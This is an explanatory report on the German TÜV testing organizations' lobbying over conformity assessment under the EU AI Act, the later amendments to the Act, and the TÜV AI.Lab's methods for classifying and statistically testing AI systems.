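# The TÜV-Verband, the TÜV AI.Lab and their lobbying on the EU AI Act

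## Who are the TÜV organizations, and which AI systems must be checked by an outside body?

The TÜV organizations are German companies that test and certify things other people make or run, such as cars, lifts, pressure vessels, factory machines and medical devices. TÜV stands for *Technischer Überwachungsverein*, or technical inspection association. TÜV SÜD, TÜV Rheinland and TÜV NORD are among the best known, and they compete with one another for customers. A joint association in Berlin, the TÜV-Verband (formerly VdTÜV), represents them in politics. It wants independent bodies to check risky AI systems before they go on sale, and its members would earn money from those checks. Under the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, the company behind a system can often do the check alone.

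### From steam boilers to AI policy

TÜV inspection began with steam boilers, whose explosions killed people in the nineteenth century. Boiler owners founded associations whose engineers inspected the members' boilers, and German states came to accept these inspections in place of their own. TÜV SÜD goes back to one such association, founded in 1866. TÜV Rheinland's annual report, *Unternehmensbericht 2025* (2026), dates the company's start as an independent tester to 1872.

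The system still resembles the one set up for boilers. The state makes a check compulsory, private engineers carry it out, and the owner or manufacturer pays them. EU product law has since formalized this arrangement. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) describes how private bodies verify products while one national accreditation body, a non-profit public authority, assesses and monitors the verifiers. In Germany that authority is DAkkS. Four DAkkS staff members wrote the article, so they know the system from the inside and are also part of it.

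The old associations still exist as shareholders. According to an encyclopedia article, *TÜV Rheinland*, a technical inspection association owns at least 25.1% of every company with "TÜV" in its name. TÜV Rheinland took in €2.98 billion in 2025, more than half of it outside Germany, and employs about 29,200 people.

The TÜV-Verband had only 14 members in June 2026, all of them organizations, according to *TÜV-Verband e.V* (2026), its entry in the Lobbyregister, the public register of those who lobby the German parliament and government. An older description, GlobalAutoRegs' *Association of Technical Inspection Agencies*, lists the members as the TÜV organizations and some industrial companies that share the association's aims. Its leaders also come from the big testing companies. Dirk Stenkamp chairs the presidium, and the two deputies are Michael Fübi, head of TÜV Rheinland, and Patrick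 Vollmer, head of TÜV SÜD.

Joachim Bühler, the association's managing director, speaks for it on AI. When Germany's coalition government collapsed in late 2024, he argued that the country should not leave national implementation of the AI Act to the next government, according to Börsen-Zeitung's *TÜV calls for swift implementation of the EU AI Act in Germany*.

The association has been in the German lobby register since January 2022, as R000008. For 2025 it declared lobbying costs of between €1,120,001 and €1,130,000. It names 25 people as lobbyists, including Bühler, Stenkamp and Fübi, but declared the equivalent of only 6.33 full-time posts, so most of the 25 must lobby alongside other work. Membership fees are its largest source of funding.

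Those totals cover everything the association lobbies on, and AI is a modest part of its list of 64 declared legislative projects. The AI Act is ninth on that list, which ranges from pressure equipment to the roadworthiness test for cars. The totals also leave out some TÜV lobbying in German politics, because large member companies register separately. TÜV Rheinland has had its own entry since March 2022, according to the Lobbyregister's *TÜV Rheinland AG* (2026). The register covers lobbying of the Bundestag and the federal government, but the AI Act came out of Brussels, where the association also works. The German figures are therefore a poor guide to what it has spent on the Act.

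The AI project dates from 19 June 2024, shortly before the Act became law. In the Lobbyregister's *Auslegung und Anpassung der Durchführungsbestimmungen zum EU AI Act* (2025), the association says it wants the Act applied in a workable way that relies on independent testers and gives a high level of protection, above all in areas such as medicine and transport. One narrow but commercially important request is that a testing company that a state has already designated to check, say, medical devices should have AI added to that designation without having to apply again.

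The project includes three position papers. The association sent the first, which is two pages long, to Bundestag committees, members of parliament and six ministries on 7 June 2024. It sent a six-page paper to members of parliament and seven ministries on 6 November, and a fifteen-page paper to members of parliament on 8 November. The association also has a second, smaller AI project on the approval of automated vehicles, which appears in the Lobbyregister's *Themenvorschläge des TÜV Verbands zur KI-Regulierung beim automatisierten Fahren bei der Typprüfung* (2025).

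By then, people were also using the TÜV name in debates about technology. The encyclopedia article *TÜV Rheinland* notes that Germans trust the TÜV enough to attach its name to all sorts of social problems when they want more control and transparency. One example is "Algorithmen-TÜV", an inspectorate for algorithms. The slogan works because German drivers know what a TÜV inspection is, but it leaves open whether the inspector would be a public agency or a private company, whether it would read the code or only test the results, and whether it would inspect before the sale or after a complaint.

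The TÜV-Verband sees outside checks of AI largely as an extension of product inspection. During the final negotiations on the Act, it argued in its *Stellungnahme zu AI Act-Trilogverhandlungen* (2023) that only an independent check can rule out the provider's conflicts of interest, and that inspectors generally need access to material such as source code and training data.

### What counts as a check

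EU product law has its own words for all this, and the dispute over AI turns on them.

A *conformity assessment* is the procedure that shows a product meets its legal requirements before it goes on sale. The AI Act requires one for *high-risk AI systems*, the category with the strictest product rules. The *provider*, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must show that the system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data quality, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy and security. General-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, come under separate rules and do not go through this procedure.

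An assessment that the provider carries out alone is a *self-assessment*, which the Act calls internal control, and one that an independent body carries out is a *third-party assessment*. A *notified body* is a testing organization that a state has designated to do the third-party assessments EU law requires. It must be competent, impartial and independent of the companies it checks, and accreditation is the preferred way to prove competence. Several TÜV companies are already notified bodies under older product laws.

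*Harmonised standards* are technical standards that European standards organizations write because legal requirements such as "appropriate accuracy" are too vague for engineers to build to. Once the EU has cited such a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding part of the law. Where standards are late, the Commission can adopt *common specifications* that serve the same purpose.

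Under one part of the AI Act, whether an outside body must check an AI system depends on technical standards. The TÜV-Verband is a member of DIN, the German standards institute, and its statutes list helping to shape laws and standards as one of its tasks.

### The routes in Article 43

Under Article 43 of the Act, the procedure depends on why a system counts as high-risk. A system can qualify because it is part of a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, or because people use it for a purpose listed in Annex III.

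Section A of Annex I covers regulated products such as toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. An AI system in this group is high-risk if it is one of these products or a safety component of one, and if the product law already requires a third-party assessment. The provider then follows the product's usual assessment procedure, which also covers the AI requirements.

AI in a product counts as high-risk only if product law already requires an outside body to assess that product. If the law lets the manufacturer assess the product alone, the AI inside it falls outside the category, even when it performs a safety function. Jacobs and colleagues regard this as a serious flaw, because machine learning can make a product more dangerous than lawmakers assumed when they set the risk classes in the older law. They point out that, according to the Act's own preamble, sectoral product law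 does not deal with risks specific to AI. The defence of the rule is that it avoids two parallel inspections of one product, a goal the Commission had set before it drafted the Act.

They also found that the outside check varies a good deal between products. The Act's own notified-body procedure includes an audit of the provider's quality management system, the internal rules by which a company designs, tests and monitors its products. Several of the older product procedures do not include one. Such an audit matters more for software than for a boiler, because the provider may keep changing the software after the sale, and examining one version reveals little about how the company will handle the next.

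Vehicles are in Section B of Annex I, and Article 43 does not apply to them. The EU is to add AI requirements to the vehicle approval rules later, which is why the association has a separate project on automated driving.

**Biometric systems.** Point 1 of Annex III covers systems such as those that identify people by their faces. A provider that has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications may choose between self-assessment and a notified body. If neither exists, or the provider has applied them only in part, it must use a notified body. Some exceptions apply to systems for police, immigration and asylum authorities. Once harmonised standards are available, the market for outside checks of biometric AI will shrink if providers choose the cheaper self-assessment.

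The other uses listed in Annex III, in points 2 to 8, include critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement. For these, the provider follows the internal control procedure, which does not involve a notified body, whether or not it has followed any harmonised standard. A system may fall outside the high-risk category if it only does something minor, such as a narrow procedural task, and does not materially influence a decision.

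Jacobs and colleagues finished their map while a package of amendments was still a proposal. The EU has since adopted the package, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Three of the changes concern AI in products.

One is a tighter definition of "safety component". The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains in its preamble that a system has a safety function when its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant only for convenience, efficiency or user assistance do not have one. In a lift, software that stops the doors from closing on a passenger would have a safety function, but software that groups passengers to shorten the wait would not. The grouping software could still be a safety component if its failure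 put people in danger.

Another change lets the Commission waive individual AI Act requirements where a product law in Section A already protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and requirements this covers, according to the amended text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It is therefore still undecided how much of the AI check will remain for medical devices or toys.

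The change for machinery goes furthest. Machines no longer fall directly under the AI Act, and the Commission can instead add AI requirements under the separate Machinery Regulation, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*. This does not by itself abolish outside checks, because the Machinery Regulation itself requires a third party to assess machinery whose safety functions rely on self-evolving machine learning, according to Jacobs and colleagues.

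The legislators also postponed the high-risk rules, saying that the standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the conformity assessment system, including notified bodies. The Act will take full effect only in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), whose timeline was updated in October 2026.

### A brain scan and a job application

A doctor might rely on a program that marks possible bleeds on brain scans to decide whom to treat immediately. Under the EU's Medical Devices Regulation, software that informs diagnostic decisions belongs to the highest risk class if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. That classification alone means the manufacturer needs a notified body to check the program, as it would have even before the AI Act existed.

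Under the Act, the AI in the device is high-risk because the device already requires a third-party assessment. The notified body has to examine the AI requirements together with the medical ones. It will check, for instance, what scans the manufacturer trained the program on and how a doctor can overrule it. A single procedure covers both sets of requirements, ideally carried out by one notified body with expertise in both. The TÜV-Verband has a direct stake in this arrangement, since it also organizes the interest group of Germany's notified bodies for medical devices.

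A program that ranks job applicants for an employer is also high-risk, because employment is one of the uses listed in Annex III. It must meet the same requirements, including those on data, documentation and human oversight, but the provider does the whole assessment itself. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that its design process and its plan for monitoring the program after sale match the documentation. It then affixes the CE mark and sells the program. It can buy a voluntary certification from a TÜV company if it thinks customers will value one. The first outside body with legal power to inspect the program may be a market surveillance authority, the national office that checks products already on sale.

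If either provider later makes a substantial modification that it had not planned for in the original assessment, it has to repeat the procedure, which means the maker of the scan reader goes back to the notified body and the recruitment company assesses itself again.

The difference is partly due to the size of the harm, since a missed bleed, unlike a lost job application, can kill. But the history of product law explains more of it. Medical devices had inspectors before anyone thought of regulating AI, while recruitment software had none. As an exception in the medical rules, most custom-made devices, those a manufacturer makes for one particular patient, need no third-party assessment, even in the higher risk classes. Jacobs and colleagues observe that these can include software whose errors could be fatal. A diagnostic program of that sort would not count as high-risk under the product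 route, while the program that ranks job applicants would count as high-risk.

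## What has the TÜV-Verband asked lawmakers for, and what did it get?

The TÜV-Verband's central demand has barely changed since the EU began drafting the AI Act. The association wants an independent body to assess every high-risk AI system before the system goes on sale. Lawmakers rejected this, so the provider of the job-ranking program may still assess its own system. The final Act does match the association's wishes on several smaller points, but the Commission or the European Parliament had usually proposed the same thing first.

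### From the White Paper to the Bundestag hearing

The Commission itself raised the idea of outside checks when it wrote in its White Paper of February 2020 that high-risk AI would need an objective assessment before sale. This could include testing, inspection or certification, and checks of the algorithms and data sets. The Commission called its goal an "ecosystem of trust". The association later took up that phrase, arguing that such an ecosystem needs both rules and checks that match the risk.

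The draft Act of April 2021 was much narrower. For the uses in Annex III, it required an outside check only for some biometric systems, as Article 43 does now. The preamble gave a reason, which remains in the final Act, for limiting third-party assessment at least in an initial phase: professional certifiers' experience is in product safety, and the other systems pose different kinds of risk. The association replied with a position paper in August 2021.

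The TÜV-Verband made its case at more length in its *Stellungnahme zum Fragenkatalog* (2022), written evidence for a hearing of the Bundestag's digital committee on 26 September 2022, where Bühler represented the association. The committee had asked how reliable a provider's own assessment is, and whether sensitive areas need an external one. The association called self-assessment insufficient.

The TÜV-Verband argued first that notified bodies are independent because they neither develop nor use the system, so they have no stake in the result, and because the state monitors them continuously. This definition of independence leaves out the fee, which the provider pays. The association also said its members knew from other product areas that manufacturers often lack the skills or equipment for a full check, but it gave no figures. Its third argument was that dangerous AI should need outside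 checks because medical devices and lifts already do.

The Commission questioned whether certifiers know enough about risks such as discrimination in hiring, and experience with lifts does not show that they do. In the same document, the association conceded that legislators and standards bodies had more work to do to turn ethical principles into practical test tools. It still wanted an independent body to examine data sets and algorithms for discrimination.

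In its evidence, the association also proposed deleting self-assessment from Article 43(1)(a). Taken literally, that would have removed the option only for providers of biometric systems, because Article 43(2) sets the rule for recruitment, education and the other uses. The surrounding text makes clear that the association meant all high-risk systems.

The TÜV-Verband also pointed out that an AI toy would not count as high-risk if toy law required no outside check, and asked lawmakers to re-examine the older product laws with AI in mind. It objected to a draft by the Czech presidency of the Council, the body of member-state governments, that dropped the requirement for a new assessment after a substantial modification. The final Act still ties the high-risk category for such products to existing product checks, so the toy remains outside it. The Act does require a new assessment after a substantial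 modification, as the Commission's original draft had.

The association wanted people to be able to recognise clearly when they are dealing with an AI system, and it wanted third parties to confirm that providers comply with transparency rules. Article 50 of the Act requires providers to ensure that people are told when they are dealing with an AI system, and to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable format, but it does not require third parties to confirm compliance.

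The Act leaves one way to achieve the association's main goal without a new law. Article 43(6) lets the Commission extend third-party assessment to the remaining Annex III uses. The Commission must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

### Conflicts of interest, source code and the final negotiations

By July 2023 the Council and the Parliament had settled their positions, and both had kept self-assessment. The TÜV-Verband's *Empfehlungen zu den AI Act-Trilogverhandlungen* (2023), a seven-page paper for the three-way talks with the Commission, rejected it again. Under self-assessment, the company that wants to sell a system also decides whether it is fit for sale, and the association held that only an independent check can exclude this conflict of interest. It added that such a check ensures that the system meets all the legal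 requirements. That is a much stronger claim, because an independent tester can still miss a fault.

The TÜV-Verband said notified bodies generally need full access to all the necessary data, such as source code and the training and validation data. Both the Council and the Parliament wanted to restrict this access. The association thought this was unjustified because testing bodies already have strict duties to protect trade secrets.

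The TÜV-Verband got part of what it wanted. Under Annex VII of the Act, a notified body receives full access to training, validation and test data where this is relevant and necessary for its task. It can also obtain the trained model and its parameters, the numbers the system has learned, but only on a reasoned request and after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. The Commission's 2021 draft had offered access to source code on request, but the final provision omits it. This omission may matter less for neural networks, because the learned parameters largely determine what the system does and the surrounding code may be short.

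The association also criticised the Parliament's proposed opt-out, under which a provider could notify an authority that its system was not really high-risk. It feared that providers would use the opt-out to avoid the high-risk rules, and doubted that authorities could answer within three months. The exemption in the final Act is looser in one respect, because the provider documents its own judgement and registers the system but does not have to wait for an authority's answer.

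The smaller requests in the 2023 paper fared better.

| Request in 2023 | Who had proposed it | Final AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Name human-centred, trustworthy AI as a goal in Article 1 | Parliament | Included |
| Let firms build the AI rules into an existing quality management system | Parliament | Allowed for firms with such duties under product law |
| Limit certificates to four years | Parliament | Four years for Annex III uses, five for AI in products |
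| Make regulatory sandboxes (supervised test environments) compulsory | Parliament | At least one per member state, joint ones allowed |
| Give no presumption of conformity to systems that have been through a sandbox | The association, against Parliament's text | No presumption, but testers must take sandbox reports positively into account |
| Measure and record the energy use of AI systems | Parliament | Only documentation of energy use by general-purpose models |
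| Consider financial support for compliance costs, especially for small firms | The association | Assessment fees must be lower for small firms |

Most of these requests endorsed the Parliament's text, so their match with the final law is little evidence of influence. The sandbox rule is a better candidate, because the association opposed the Parliament's position and the final law took the association's side, but its paper shows only that it asked for this. The last row is a mixed result for the testing companies. They had suggested that lawmakers look for ways to fund compliance, but the Act instead puts some of the cost on whoever charges for the assessment.

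### Machines, medical devices and cars

In 2023 the association again asked for a review of the older product laws, this time as a legal duty. The Act contains no such general duty. A review can lead to new requirements. For example, when the EU replaced its machinery rules with Regulation 2023/1230, it introduced an outside check for self-evolving safety functions. The EU adopted that regulation in June 2023, the month before the association's paper, so the paper cannot have caused the change.

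The association wanted no overlapping or contradictory requirements for medical devices between the AI Act and the Medical Devices Regulation, and it welcomed a Parliament proposal on conflicts between the two. The single assessment procedure in the final Act largely meets that concern. The AI requirements for cars under Regulation 2018/858, the vehicle approval law named in the association's separate Lobbyregister entry, have not yet been set.

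### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, before most of the high-risk rules had taken effect, the European Commission proposed amending the Act. It gave much the same reasons as legislators did later. One of them, the slow designation of notified bodies, was awkward for the TÜV-Verband, which had argued for years that these bodies should carry out more of the conformity assessments.

The TÜV-Verband's *Evaluierung des EU-Vorschlags COM(2025) 836 (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), entered in the lobby register on 16 February, asks for legal certainty and workable procedures for designating testing bodies. Its full German title describes the assessment as "im Sinne der Prüfstellen", roughly "in the interests of the testing bodies". TÜV Rheinland's *Evaluierung des EU-Vorschlags COM(2025) 836 (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), registered in June, adds that simplification must not lower protection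 for consumers, safety or fundamental rights, and asks for clear rules on testing general-purpose models. The wording is evidently shared, because TÜV Rheinland's entry names the TÜV-Verband as the party making these demands.

The Commission's proposal partly met the association's earlier request to avoid a second notification. It would let a body seeking designation under both the AI Act and a product law file one application and undergo one assessment. This may not have resulted from the association's lobbying, because the association had sent its registered papers on the subject to politicians in Berlin, and the Commission had its own reason to speed up the process.

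Another part of the draft would have hurt testers. BSI, the British standards and certification company, warned that the draft removed the provisions on data sets from the assessment of AI in regulated products. As BSI read the draft, a notified body checking the brain-scan program could no longer review or test the data the manufacturer had used. Testers of medical devices and some other products would then lose the access to data that the association had argued for in 2023.

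The proposed delay was at most 16 months for certain high-risk duties and was linked to the availability of standards, according to the DIHK, the umbrella body of Germany's chambers of commerce. By 10 April 2026 the Council and the Parliament had each put forward a compromise, according to Der Mittelstandsverbund's *Omnibus zum AI-Act* (2026). Some lawmakers and industry groups wanted to go further and move high-risk products into Section B of Annex I, where the Act's requirements do not apply directly. A group of organizations warned in an open letter of 11 March, *Keine Fragmentierung der EU KI-Regulierung* (2026), that this would fragment the rules and create more legal uncertainty. Legislators eventually moved machinery into Section B, but not all the products.

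They also replaced the link to standards with fixed dates:

| High-risk systems | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and biometrics | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The job-ranking program therefore has to comply eight months before the brain-scan program. Most of the TÜV companies' compulsory AI work comes last, because the Act requires notified bodies most often for products. In a September press release, two months after the changes took effect, the association asked the EU not to hollow out the Act any further, which suggests it thought the package had already weakened the Act.

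### Germany's implementing law

The AI Act applies directly in Germany, but each member state has to decide which authorities enforce it and who designates the notified bodies. Germany does this in the KI-MIG (*KI-Marktüberwachungs- und Innovationsförderungsgesetz*, or AI market surveillance and innovation promotion act). The digital ministry's draft dates from 12 September 2025, and the TÜV-Verband registered its interest on 10 October. According to its *Anpassung des KI-Marktüberwachungs- und Innovationsförderungsgesetz (KI-MIG)* (2025), it wanted efficient supervision, and legal and planning certainty for notified bodies, especially in the criteria for accrediting and designating them.

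In July 2026 the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, cleared the law. In *KI-MIG* (2026), a press release of 10 July, the TÜV-Verband welcomed the decision to concentrate AI market surveillance at the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for energy, telecoms and post, and called for the authorities to build up their surveillance and designation processes quickly. That does not mean the association brought the decision about. The ministry had chosen the Bundesnetzagentur in its draft before the association registered its lobbying, and the Bundesnetzagentur also lists bundled supervision and the avoidance of duplicate structures among the aims for Germany's AI oversight.

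A testing company cannot sell a legally required assessment until the state has designated it, so the speed of designation matters commercially. Market surveillance matters for the systems that no notified body assesses. The TÜV Association's *Strengthening market surveillance* (2026), a paper on product law in general, argues that surveillance starts only once products are in circulation and that the authorities are short of money and staff. It cites an EU figure that authorities checked only 82 of every million products entering the market in 2024. It proposes more third-party assessment before sale, which companies pay for and which relieves the state. The figure covers physical imports, many of them cheap parcels, so it is weak evidence of how often the Bundesnetzagentur will inspect recruitment software, though the argument about cost applies more readily to AI.

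Germany is also planning an AI Security Institute, following a decision by the National Security Council, a federal government body. The TÜV-Verband welcomed the decision and asked for close ties between research and practice. By September it was also asking for funding for the institute, as part of a wider campaign on the most capable AI models.

### Testing the most capable models

When the association wrote its 2023 paper, ChatGPT was less than a year old and lawmakers were still arguing over whether the Act should cover the models behind it. Like the Parliament, the association wanted to regulate these models directly. It proposed basic duties for every provider of such a model, and the full high-risk requirements for especially risky models. It also wanted notified bodies to examine any models that lawmakers judged highly critical.

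The Parliament had planned to let providers assess their own models internally, on the ground that testing bodies lacked the expertise. The association admitted that no comprehensive test tools existed, but said this was a problem for anyone assessing such a model, including the company that built it, and so was no reason to prefer the provider. It added that transition periods would give standards bodies and testers time to develop the tools. The weak point in this argument is that the developer already knows the model and has the computers to run it, while an outside tester would have to obtain the knowledge and the access.

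The final Act sets two levels of duties for providers of general-purpose models. This loosely resembles the association's proposal, but notified bodies have no role at either level. All providers must document their models, with some exceptions for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 computing operations, must also evaluate the model, try to provoke dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office supervises them.

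The association broadened its demands in September 2026. A news report, *TÜV will Pflichtprüfung für KI-Sprachmodelle* (2026), described its call for independent safety tests of language models such as ChatGPT before release, and its objection that involving testers only during development was not enough. On 21 September the TÜV-Verband formally called for compulsory tests of "frontier models", the most capable ones, before they enter the market. Its president, Stenkamp, pointed to recent safety incidents. The association also wanted international agreements to lead to binding safety rules, and more resources for the AI Office. When it elected Stenkamp, the association described him as the chief executive of TÜV NORD, one of the companies that might do such tests.

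In 2023, the TÜV-Verband asked for testing by notified bodies, which manufacturers usually hire under EU product law. Its September demand would allow either public authorities or independent testing organizations with a public mandate to do the testing. The demand leaves open who would pay. If the state chose and paid the testing organization, the developer would have less influence over it. The demand could also be met without the association's members getting the work.

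The white paper that followed, the TÜV-Verband's *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten*, written jointly with the TÜV AI.Lab, asks for independent tests, for Germany and Europe to build their own testing capacity, and for a binding international framework. According to "Frontier-KI", an article published on 3 November 2026 in *manage it*, a German magazine for IT managers, evaluators would examine a model during development and before release, and continue to assess it in operation. They would look at what the model can do, how well its safeguards work and the conditions in which people use it. The plan would also cover models from outside Europe.

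At each of these stages, current law relies mainly on the developer. During development and before release, the provider of a model with systemic risk runs the required evaluations itself or chooses someone to run them. The EU's voluntary code of practice asks for independent external evaluators in some cases, but the Act does not require a model to pass an outside evaluation before release. Once a model is on the market, the AI Office can demand information, evaluate the model and appoint independent experts to help. In serious cases, the Commission can require the provider to restrict or withdraw it. The Commission's enforcement powers apply from 2 August 2026. The white paper would replace these optional interventions with a series of mandatory checks by the authorities or their testers, the first of them before the public can use the model.

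The plan would also use the TÜV companies' experience in their older trade. Where a model controls an industrial plant, a vehicle or part of the energy supply, testing organizations that know those sectors would help assess it. This partly answers the doubt about expertise, since a specialist in pressure equipment may know which mistakes in a chemical plant are dangerous without knowing how to test a language model for hacking skills. *manage it* notes that the whole plan is a political demand and that no general testing duty of this kind exists.

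## How do the TÜV AI.Lab and the TÜV companies test AI?

Much of the AI assessment that the TÜV companies sell today consists of reviewing documents, and only some of their schemes also include software tests. All of these assessments are voluntary so far. The companies develop part of this work jointly through the TÜV AI.Lab and compete with one another to sell the rest.

### Who owns the Lab

Five testing companies founded the TÜV AI.Lab in October 2023. The partner page *TÜV AI.Lab GmbH* from EUSAIR, an EU project on regulatory sandboxes, lists them as TÜV SÜD, TÜV Rheinland, TÜV NORD, TÜV Hessen and TÜV Thüringen. The TÜV-Verband is not a founder, but it works closely with the Lab and wrote the white paper on frontier models with it. The joint venture is a separate company, which EUSAIR describes as independent, but its owners sell the kind of test it designs.

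Franziska Weindauer, who runs the Lab, has a background in policy. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Franziska Weindauer*, she advised the German Federal Chancellery on digital policy, headed the policy department of the digital industry association Bitkom, and worked for a member of the European Parliament. EUSAIR lists her with an AI solution architect, a certification manager, and an accountant who also manages the team. These are the people on one project, so the Lab's staff may be larger.

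The TÜV companies began working on AI testing before the Lab existed. Their association produced white papers in 2021 and 2022 with the Fraunhofer HHI research institute and Germany's federal office for information security. Fraunhofer HHI's *Evaluation of the Quality of AI Systems* describes the second paper, which proposed an initial concept for a "Certification Readiness Matrix". The institute and the federal office also developed prototype test criteria for medical AI.

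### Sorting a system into a risk class

A company first has to know which rules apply to its AI system. According to TÜV SÜD, the Lab's AI Act Risk Navigator, a free online tool, turns the Act's classification rules into multiple-choice questions with references to the legal text. The Lab's staff also teach companies to classify systems without the tool. *Prüfung und Zertifizierung von KI in der Praxis* (Weindauer and von Janowski, 2024) includes a decision tree, drawn for a September 2024 workshop with smaller companies, that follows the Act in a few steps.

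For the program that ranks job applicants, the tree would start with whether its field of use appears in Annex I or Annex III. It does, because Annex III covers recruitment. The next question is whether the program only assists, which is the tree's shorthand for the exemption for minor tasks. The provider might answer no, because the ranking determines whose application a recruiter reads first. The last question is which annex applies. Since it is Annex III, the program would be classed as high-risk and have to meet strict requirements, with an internal check. The brain-scan program would branch off at that last question, pass through Section A of Annex I and end at a third-party assessment.

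Systems that fall outside both annexes, or that only assist, instead get questions about whether they deal directly with people, generate content such as text that nobody revises, or recognise emotions. If they do any of these, transparency duties apply. Otherwise, they are in the lowest class and have no requirements.

The recruitment program's classification depends heavily on the question about assistance. A provider could argue that the program merely prepares the recruiter's decision, and the tree would then take it out of the high-risk class. Under the Act, however, an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, and scoring applicants on their personal data will usually be profiling. The tree has no branch for profiling, and Weindauer and von Janowski label it a simple heuristic that omits some exceptions. Their list of Annex III fields also leaves out employment, although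 an earlier slide gives HR systems as the example of high risk. The Navigator's references to the law should help users avoid such mistakes.

The Navigator's result depends on what the provider enters. According to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, classification comes after establishing whether the software is an AI system and what purpose the provider has specified for it. Both can be contentious. The Commission's draft guidelines include practical examples but were still open for consultation until 23 July 2026, according to its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. TÜV SÜD says in a release on the press portal PresseBox that the Navigator does not replace a legal evaluation.

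Results can also go out of date. The 2024 tree places machinery under Section A, but legislators removed machinery from that section in July 2026. A risk class also shows only which duties the provider has, so the recruitment program could be excellent or useless whether it is classed as high-risk or minimal-risk.

### From "robust" to a pass mark

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness but gives no figure. The TÜV companies know how to fill such a gap for hardware. *KI macht Fehler. Wie der TÜV sie daran hindern will* (Juergens, 2026) describes testers who throw hailstones at solar panels and drive over charging cables for electric cars to see how much crushing they can take, tests in which both the threat and the damage are obvious.

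To test software for robustness, someone first has to decide what should stay stable and under which disturbances. For the brain-scan program, the criterion might be that it still finds bleeds when a patient has moved or a hospital uses a different scanner. Testers would then measure the share of bleeds the program misses on such scans, and the pass mark would be the highest acceptable share. For the recruitment program, a sensible criterion might be that rewording a CV without changing its content barely affects the applicant's rank. Both tests measure robustness, but their scores cannot be compared.

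TÜV AUSTRIA, which is not among the Lab's founders, has published an approach to the statistical part. TÜV AUSTRIA's *Requirements and Proposed Solutions for the Assessment of AI Systems*, a position paper of November 2023, names three necessary elements:

- a definition of the intended use precise enough for testers to draw random cases from it
- minimum performance requirements that depend on the risk
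- a statistically valid test on independent random samples

Nessler, Doms and Hochreiter (2023) make the scientific case for such a test in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*. They want it to be the mandatory core of every conformity assessment, and they object that the Act never mentions random sampling, even in Article 10, which covers data. The three researchers come from the partnership that built TÜV AUSTRIA's scheme, so their paper is not independent support for it.

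The point about random samples is still sound. If the developer picks the test scans, a high score may only show that it picked easy ones. If testers use the same test set for years, developers can tune their programs to it. Fresh random cases let testers work out how much a good result proves.

Suppose the brain-scan program may miss at most 5% of bleeds, and the testers want 95% confidence that it stays within that limit. If its true miss rate were exactly 5%, the chance of finding every bleed in a random sample of n scans with bleeds would be 0.95^n. This chance first drops below 5% at n = 59, so 59 such scans without a miss are enough for a pass. If the testers want to allow one miss, they need 93 scans. If the limit is 1% instead of 5%, they need 299 scans without a miss. (These figures are an illustration and do not come from TÜV AUSTRIA's test catalogue.)

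The arithmetic is easy and the sample need not be huge, but the other two elements are harder. The Act doesn't specify whether missing one bleed in twenty is acceptable, and a doctor, a hospital's insurer and the manufacturer may well disagree. The result also holds only for the kind of scans that the testers sampled. If all the scans came from large university hospitals, the test provides little evidence of how well the AI would work in a small clinic with an old scanner.

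TÜV AUSTRIA acknowledges much of this. It gives the example of a system trained on simulated data and then used in the real world, where the data are at least slightly different, and calls for more research before anyone relies on artificial data for safety-critical systems. It also leaves open how to set thresholds for uncertainty, since most machine-learning models give no well-founded measure of it. Yet it claims in the same paper that its procedure can already cover all three elements and guarantee that a system fulfils them. It reports successful projects in industry, driver assistance and medical diagnosis, but gives no results that an outsider could check.

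The Lab's own staff members Weindauer and von Janowski were more cautious. They told the 2024 workshop that failure probabilities cannot be calculated for AI models, that testers have few statistics to draw on, and that many areas lack established test methods, metrics and benchmarks. This is largely compatible with the sampling approach. Engineers can estimate how often a type of valve fails because many similar valves have been in use for years, whereas a sample of brain scans gives an error rate for only one version of one program in one setting, and the next update may change it. Weindauer and von Janowski therefore expected frequent changes to require continuous monitoring and, in part, new certification.

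They saw the largest gap in methods for general-purpose models. TÜV AUSTRIA's first element shows why. Testers can describe the scans a hospital will feed into a diagnostic program, but nobody can list everything people will ask a chatbot. Testers can still check a chatbot for one defined job, such as answering questions about care insurance, if experts agree on what counts as a wrong answer.

### European standards and a German quality label

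Agreed measures would normally come from harmonised standards. A joint committee of the European standards organizations CEN and CENELEC is writing these for the Act. The Lab says it supports this kind of work, and in the EUSAIR project it contributes to operational requirements and compliance standards. EUSAIR's description does not link the Lab to any particular standard.

CEN-CENELEC's technical report *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024) identifies ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, processes and services, as the preferred standard for third-party assessment of high-risk AI. The alternative would be to certify only the provider's management system, which can show that a company has a procedure for testing its software but not that a particular program works. The report also covers metrics and the difficulty of turning the Act's terms into something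 assessors can apply. Because the report is not a harmonised standard, following it gives a provider no presumption of conformity.

TÜV AUSTRIA had criticized the committee's direction a year earlier, in a 2023 position paper. It accused those writing the standards of treating real guarantees about how an AI system functions as unrealistic and too complex. It also called the discussion about what makes a data set representative nonsensical, and warned that different testing bodies could reach different conclusions under the current definition. That would be a serious problem because providers choose who tests their systems.

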